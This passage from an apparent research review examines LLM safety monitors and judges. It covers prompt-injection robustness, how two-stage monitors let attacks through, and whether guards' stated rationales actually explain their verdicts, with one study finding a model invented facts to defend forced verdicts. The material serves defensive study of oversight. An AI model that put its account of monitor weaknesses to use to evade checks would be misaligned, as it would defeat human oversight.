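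*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges' robustness also depends heavily on the prompt template, and a later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), puts the effect at up to 40 percentage points. In Subramanian's tests, replacing a choice between two answers with a checklist for each answer cut the attack success rate against Jev from 23.3% to 4.9%. The same change made one of the most robust models more vulnerable to a different injection type, so an operator has to test a new template against several types of injection.

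The evidence for capping the length of reasoning is weaker. A cap limits how much text an attacker can influence, and it saves time. But QwQ became more robust as its budget grew, so a cap could remove the benefit of reasoning while keeping some of the exposure. The effect of reasoning also depends on more than its length. Jia's team found that an agent reasoned for about as long under three types of injection, with medians between 1,087 and 1,202 tokens, yet reasoning changed V by 0.25 for one type and only 0.06 for another. A minimum length may be more useful than a maximum, since some attacks work by making a model reason less. Zaremba's team point out that operators can detect these attacks by flagging unusually short chains.

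Pairing a reasoning monitor with a single-pass one helps only if either can block an item. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that an attack fools each monitor, and q₁₂ the chance that it fools both. The attack then succeeds with probability

q₁ + q₂ − q₁₂ if both must flag the item to block it

q₁₂ if either can block it

If an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling one stage and a 10% chance of fooling the other, and the errors are independent, the attack gets through 14.5% of the time when blocking requires both stages to flag it, and 0.5% of the time when either flag is enough. Two-stage monitors such as auto mode use the first rule to reduce false alarms, so the second stage gives an attacker another chance. Under the second rule, auto mode's false positive rate would return to at least the fast check's 8.5%. Disagreement between the stages can't be used to detect attacks either, because the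 reasoning stage is meant to overrule the fast check's many false alarms.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent, especially when both stages use the same model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three judge models and 19.3% against committees of seven, and that committees of different kinds of model worked best. Le and colleagues found less benefit from combining monitors in ordinary detection, where only four of ten pairs had a higher F1 than the better monitor in the pair. Neither study paired a reasoning monitor with a single-pass one. An operator who tries this pairing could let either monitor block an action only in sessions where the agent has read outside material. This would limit the extra false alarms to the sessions most exposed to injection.

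## Whether the monitor's stated reasons explain its verdict

A rationale is grounded if it applies the policy correctly to the item, and it supports the verdict if the verdict follows from the rationale. A reader can check both by comparing the item, policy, rationale and verdict. A rationale that passes both checks can still be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on what produced the verdict inside the monitor, and testing that requires an experiment.

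Suppose the monitor in the branch case blocks every command containing the word "delete". Its rationale, that the user never named the shared branches to be deleted, is correct under the policy and supports the verdict, but had no effect on it. Testing two variations would show this. The monitor would still block the deletion if the user had named the exact branch, and it would allow a command that destroyed the branch by overwriting it with an empty one.

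### Rationales that contradict the verdict

Some verdicts contradict the monitor's stated rationale. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mismatch in *ConsisGuard*. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", so a harmful item gets through. In over-enforcement, the rationale describes the item as acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe", which produces a false alarm with no stated grounds.

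They use a language model as a judge to score each output from 1 to 10 in two ways. With *C* for the policy, *x* for the item, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the verdict, the scores are

policy grounding = J₁(C, x, r)

decision entailment = J₂(r, y)

and a weighted average of the two gives an overall consistency score. An output counts as a mismatch if its entailment score falls below a threshold.

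To train their guard, ConsisGuard, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write rationales and kept those with high consistency scores. They then located the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that mattered most for writing the rationale and those that mattered most for giving the verdict. Further training pushed the activity of these two groups towards the pattern seen in highly consistent examples.

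Guards trained on unfiltered rationales showed both kinds of mismatch. Filtering the rationales reduced both, and the attention-head training reduced them further. The seven-billion-parameter guard's average consistency score rose from between 8.0 and 8.5 before training to 9.4 afterwards. We can't tell from that average how common mismatches are, because 9.4 could mean that 7.5% of outputs scored 2 and the rest scored 10, or that nearly every output lost about half a point.

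The scores are also somewhat circular, since model judges both selected the training rationales and graded the finished guard. The guard may partly have learned to write rationales that such judges score highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases, and they recommend reading them alongside F1.

On that reading, the more consistent version of a monitor is not always the more accurate one. One three-billion-parameter version, trained without the filtered rationales, had a consistency score of 8.5 on prompts and an F1 of 74.1. Another, trained without the attention-head stage, had a lower consistency score (8.2) but a much higher F1 (80.6). On the larger model, direct preference optimisation gave more consistent outputs than ConsisGuard's own method (9.7 against 9.4) but a slightly lower F1 (80.7 against 81.6). Still, F1 was lower on the groups of outputs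 with low consistency scores, so outputs whose reasons don't match their verdicts may be good candidates for human review.

There is a firmer figure for another guard, ARBITER, which writes arguments for both sides and compares them before giving its verdict. Islam and colleagues had two annotators read 200 of its outputs, and the written comparison matched the final label in about 85% of them. Some of the other 15% may be comparisons that don't favor either side, because ARBITER has only 40 tokens for this step.

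The comparison reached the correct label in about 80% of cases. ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its final label would be right about 86% of the time on a sample like this one, half safe and half unsafe. The final label was therefore probably more accurate than the reasoning before it, so it must have depended partly on something other than that reasoning.

### Whether the chain changes the verdict

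Na argues that a reasoning guard mostly justifies a decision it has already made. In Na's account, the guard forms a first verdict, y₀, from the item alone, writes a chain of thought that usually supports it, and then gives its final verdict, *y*. If

P(y = y₀) ≥ 1 − ε

then the chain overturns the first verdict on at most a share ε of items. A small ε would leave the chain little opportunity to correct mistakes.

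Na supports this with two measurements. The first is the resampling result from the discussion of recall, where a majority vote over several chains changed the verdict on 5.08% of items. For the second, Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on the guard's state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's confidence that the item was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the chain and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the chain.

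But resampling doesn't measure ε, which concerns the verdict the guard would have given without a chain. Resampling only compares verdicts that followed one. A guard's verdict could depend entirely on its chain and still rarely change when resampled, because chains from the same model about the same item will usually agree. If 97% of the chains it might write about an item end in "unsafe", a fresh sample will nearly always give the same verdict.

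Switching the reasoning off is a more direct way to estimate ε. When Chegini and colleagues did this to their trained Llama monitor, its accuracy on the OpenAI Moderation set fell by 14.8 points, so at least 14.8% of its verdicts must have changed. This estimate is also flawed, because the monitor had always reasoned in training, and the answer it gives without reasoning may differ from the initial verdict it forms before writing out its reasons.

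The probe's results have other possible explanations. If 0.67 is an average over many items, it could stay flat while the confidence for individual items moved in opposite directions. That figure is also strangely low for the moment of the verdict, when the reasoning guard's own verdict probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, so the probe seems to miss part of what determines the verdict. An early sign of harm in the guard's internal state may show only that the guard has read a harmful item.

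A stronger test would change the chain itself. With *r* for the guard's own chain and r′ for one that argues the opposite, the comparison is between

P(unsafe | x, r) and P(unsafe | x, r′)

If the two are nearly always equal, the chain is idle.

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) ran a test of this kind on LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in its output in any order instead of left to right. It had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a factual claim. Its verdict settled within the first few steps, even when the prompt told it to write the justification first. By Na's reasoning, the justification should have made no difference.

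Devasier forced the model, LLaDA, to accept wrong verdicts and write justifications for them. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts. For example, LLaDA was forced to reject the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. It wrote that the confirmation took place on September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

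Devasier then fed these corrupted justifications back to the model, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and asked for a new verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86.2% when LLaDA wrote its own verdict and justification and 97.1% when it was given justifications by human annotators. Some of the human justifications probably gave the answer away in other words, but the drop to 57.3% is hard to explain unless the verdict depends on the justification. An early verdict is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning has no effect on the verdict.

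The verdict's dependence on the justification also reduced accuracy. When Devasier delayed the verdict until the model had written 90% of the justification, accuracy fell to 71.9% because mistakes in the justification overturned verdicts that were initially correct. Unlike most monitors, LLaDA can revise its whole output while generating it, so the same test on an ordinary guard model could give a different result.

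Chegini and colleagues also tested the effect of the reasoning text by interrupting chains. One chain raised the probability of "unsafe" from 9% to 99% on a harmless message, so a rationale can be faithful and still be wrong. Na studied a guard trained on arguments that always fit the label, and such a guard may well reach its verdict sooner.

### How irrelevant cues change verdicts and reasons

A rationale is also suspect if the verdict responds to something that shouldn't matter and the rationale doesn't mention it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this in five open models of seven to nine billion parameters, which had to choose the better of two summaries. In most of the tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other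 to an older summarisation method. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them or replaced them with a meaningless badge. A judge passes if

P(ranking | texts, cue) = P(ranking | texts)

and its explanations also stay the same on average.

Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation did badly. They first judged pairs with swapped labels, and when the researchers then revealed the original labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Labels could also affect the explanation when the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, the wording of about 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with at most 10% for three of the other judges.

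Style had a smaller effect on verdicts. Padding one summary with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone raised its share of favourable verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 30% and 67% of the explanations used language that matched the cue.

Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift in verdicts to between 8 and 14 points. However, the prompt printed in the paper still has the judge output its verdict before its explanation, so this result doesn't show that reasoning before a verdict increases the shift. In a different procedure, the judge first quoted passages relevant to each criterion, then scored the summaries from these notes alone, without being able to change them. The shift was then at most two points, and the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels.

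Part of this stability comes from ties. With labels hidden, the evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while the plain judges almost never did. It is hard to change the verdict of a judge that keeps answering "tie", but a safety monitor usually has to allow or block. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. Even so, a similar procedure would be easy to try in a monitor. In the branch case, the monitor would have to copy out the user's request and the relevant rule before writing anything else.

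### Deleting the words a guard cites

ARBITER ends its output by quoting the words that make a prompt unsafe, and a quotation is easier to test than an argument. Islam and colleagues deleted the quoted words from the prompt, ran ARBITER again and measured the average fall in its probability of "unsafe":

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ′)

Here pᵢ is the probability for prompt *i* before the deletion, and pᵢ′ is the probability after it. The table shows the average probabilities for guards tested on the same dataset they trained on.

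| Dataset | Original prompt | First quoted phrase deleted | All quoted phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

In six further tests on unfamiliar datasets, deleting every quoted phrase left the average between 0.22 and 0.43.

The verdict depends on these words, but deleting them also changes what the prompt means. Without its last two words, "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer a dangerous question, and any competent guard should become less confident that it is unsafe, even one that reached its verdict on other grounds and picked out the alarming words afterwards. Islam and colleagues report no control that deleted the same number of other words, which would have shown how much of the drop in confidence is specific to the quoted words.

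On WildGuardMix, the average stayed above 0.5 after all the quoted phrases were removed, so ARBITER must also have relied on words it didn't quote. The test covers only unsafe prompts that ARBITER correctly flagged, so it doesn't show whether the quotations explain false alarms, which are the verdicts people are most likely to dispute.

### Teachers that already know the label

The way developers produce training traces is one likely cause of unfaithful rationales. GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's traces to fit labels it had been given, and DeepSeek-R1 did the same for ConsisGuard. Islam and colleagues object that this encourages reasoning in support of a predetermined decision. A teacher model given the label "unsafe" is unlikely to consider what would have made the item safe, so the guard is trained on few examples in which the reasoning starts toward one verdict and ends at another.

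Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, encountered this problem while training models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. They gave a teacher model the facts of each case and the court's judgment. Without prescribed steps, the model wrote explanations that started from the judgment and worked backwards. The researchers then made it follow four steps in order: extract the facts, find the relevant statute, determine the charge and predict the sentence.

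To measure the difference, the researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each kind of explanation and kept everything else fixed. The model first learned to imitate the explanations, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps. People with legal backgrounds then changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug. The model passed a case if the statute, charge or sentence it gave changed in the direction the law required.

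| Training | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Step-by-step explanations, imitation only | 61% |
| Step-by-step explanations, then reinforcement learning | 83% |
| Answer-first explanations, then reinforcement learning | 60% |

Changing the teacher's instructions raised the final pass rate by 23 points and made the predicted sentences more accurate. But forward explanations weren't enough by themselves, since the model that only imitated them passed 61% of the cases.

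The teacher still saw the judgment, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations may be rationalisations. The test also shows only that the verdict responds to the facts, not that it depends on the written reasoning. A single-pass classifier that writes no reasoning could pass every case. For a safety monitor, a tester could change "clean up old branches" to a request that names the exact branch, check whether the verdict changes, and then repeat the test with the old chain of thought left in place. If the verdict changes only when the monitor can write a new chain, the verdict depends at least partly on the chain.

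Hiding the label from the teacher creates a different problem, because the teacher may then argue for the wrong side. Some of ARBITER's traces presumably did, since its base model wrote them without seeing the labels. Training attached the correct label to every trace, so on those examples the guard in effect learned to contradict its own argument. Another part of the training pushes the comparison towards the correct side, but these examples may still account for some of the mismatches the annotators found.

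A developer could keep only the traces in which the teacher reaches the correct label without being shown it. This would remove the contradictions, but also many of the hardest examples. A guard can also develop its own reasoning through reinforcement learning, but rewarding only correct labels doesn't penalise reasons that did not affect the verdict.

### What people can do with an unfaithful rationale

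An unfaithful rationale can still be useful when a person can check it against the item and the policy. If a monitor blocks the deletion of a local branch and cites a rule meant for shared branches, the policy writer can see that the rule needs clearer wording. After rewording it, the writer should run the monitor on the item again, because the misreading may not have caused the block.

Someone who appeals a verdict needs a rule and a fact to dispute. The person deciding the appeal has to judge whether the policy supports the verdict, and a grounded rationale helps them do so whether or not it is faithful. In a long agent session, a rationale can also point a reviewer to the relevant steps, for example where the agent copied a password file and the later upload. The reviewer can then check both and reach their own conclusion.

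Faithfulness matters more when people use a rationale to predict what the monitor will do or to find the cause of a mistake. In the example of the monitor that blocks the word "delete", a developer who believed the rationale would advise users to name their branches exactly, but the monitor would keep blocking them.

Na treats the value of a readable rationale as separate from accuracy, and suggests adding one to a label-only guard only when somebody asks for it, which avoids generating a chain of reasoning for every item. But a model that writes its reasons after its verdict may defend that verdict even when it is wrong, as LLaDA did 56% of the time. Because LLaDA did not do so in the other 44% of cases, an operator could use disagreement as a safeguard and send an item to a person when the model's rationale contradicts the verdict it was asked to justify.

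There is little evidence on whether rationales make human reviewers more accurate. People can recognise some faults in them. The two annotators who read ARBITER's outputs agreed on at least 95% of their judgements about its reasoning, and three legal experts who graded Kang's models also agreed substantially. But their job was to grade the reasoning, and a reviewer with a long queue of alerts may read less carefully.

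The relabelling exercise by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a test of influence. Its annotators could see GuardReasoner's explanations, and some explanations may have led them to accept the guard's mistakes. Having a second group recheck the same items without the explanations would have helped to show how often this happened.

A proper trial would give some reviewers the verdict alone and others the verdict with its rationale, and would include many wrong verdicts. It should report results for right and wrong verdicts separately, because overall accuracy could hide a drop in the number of mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose 90% of a monitor's verdicts are right. Suppose also that rationales raise the share of right verdicts that reviewers accept from 90% to 98%, but cut the share of wrong verdicts that they overturn from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy would rise from 87% to about 91%, even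 though reviewers would catch half as many of the monitor's mistakes.
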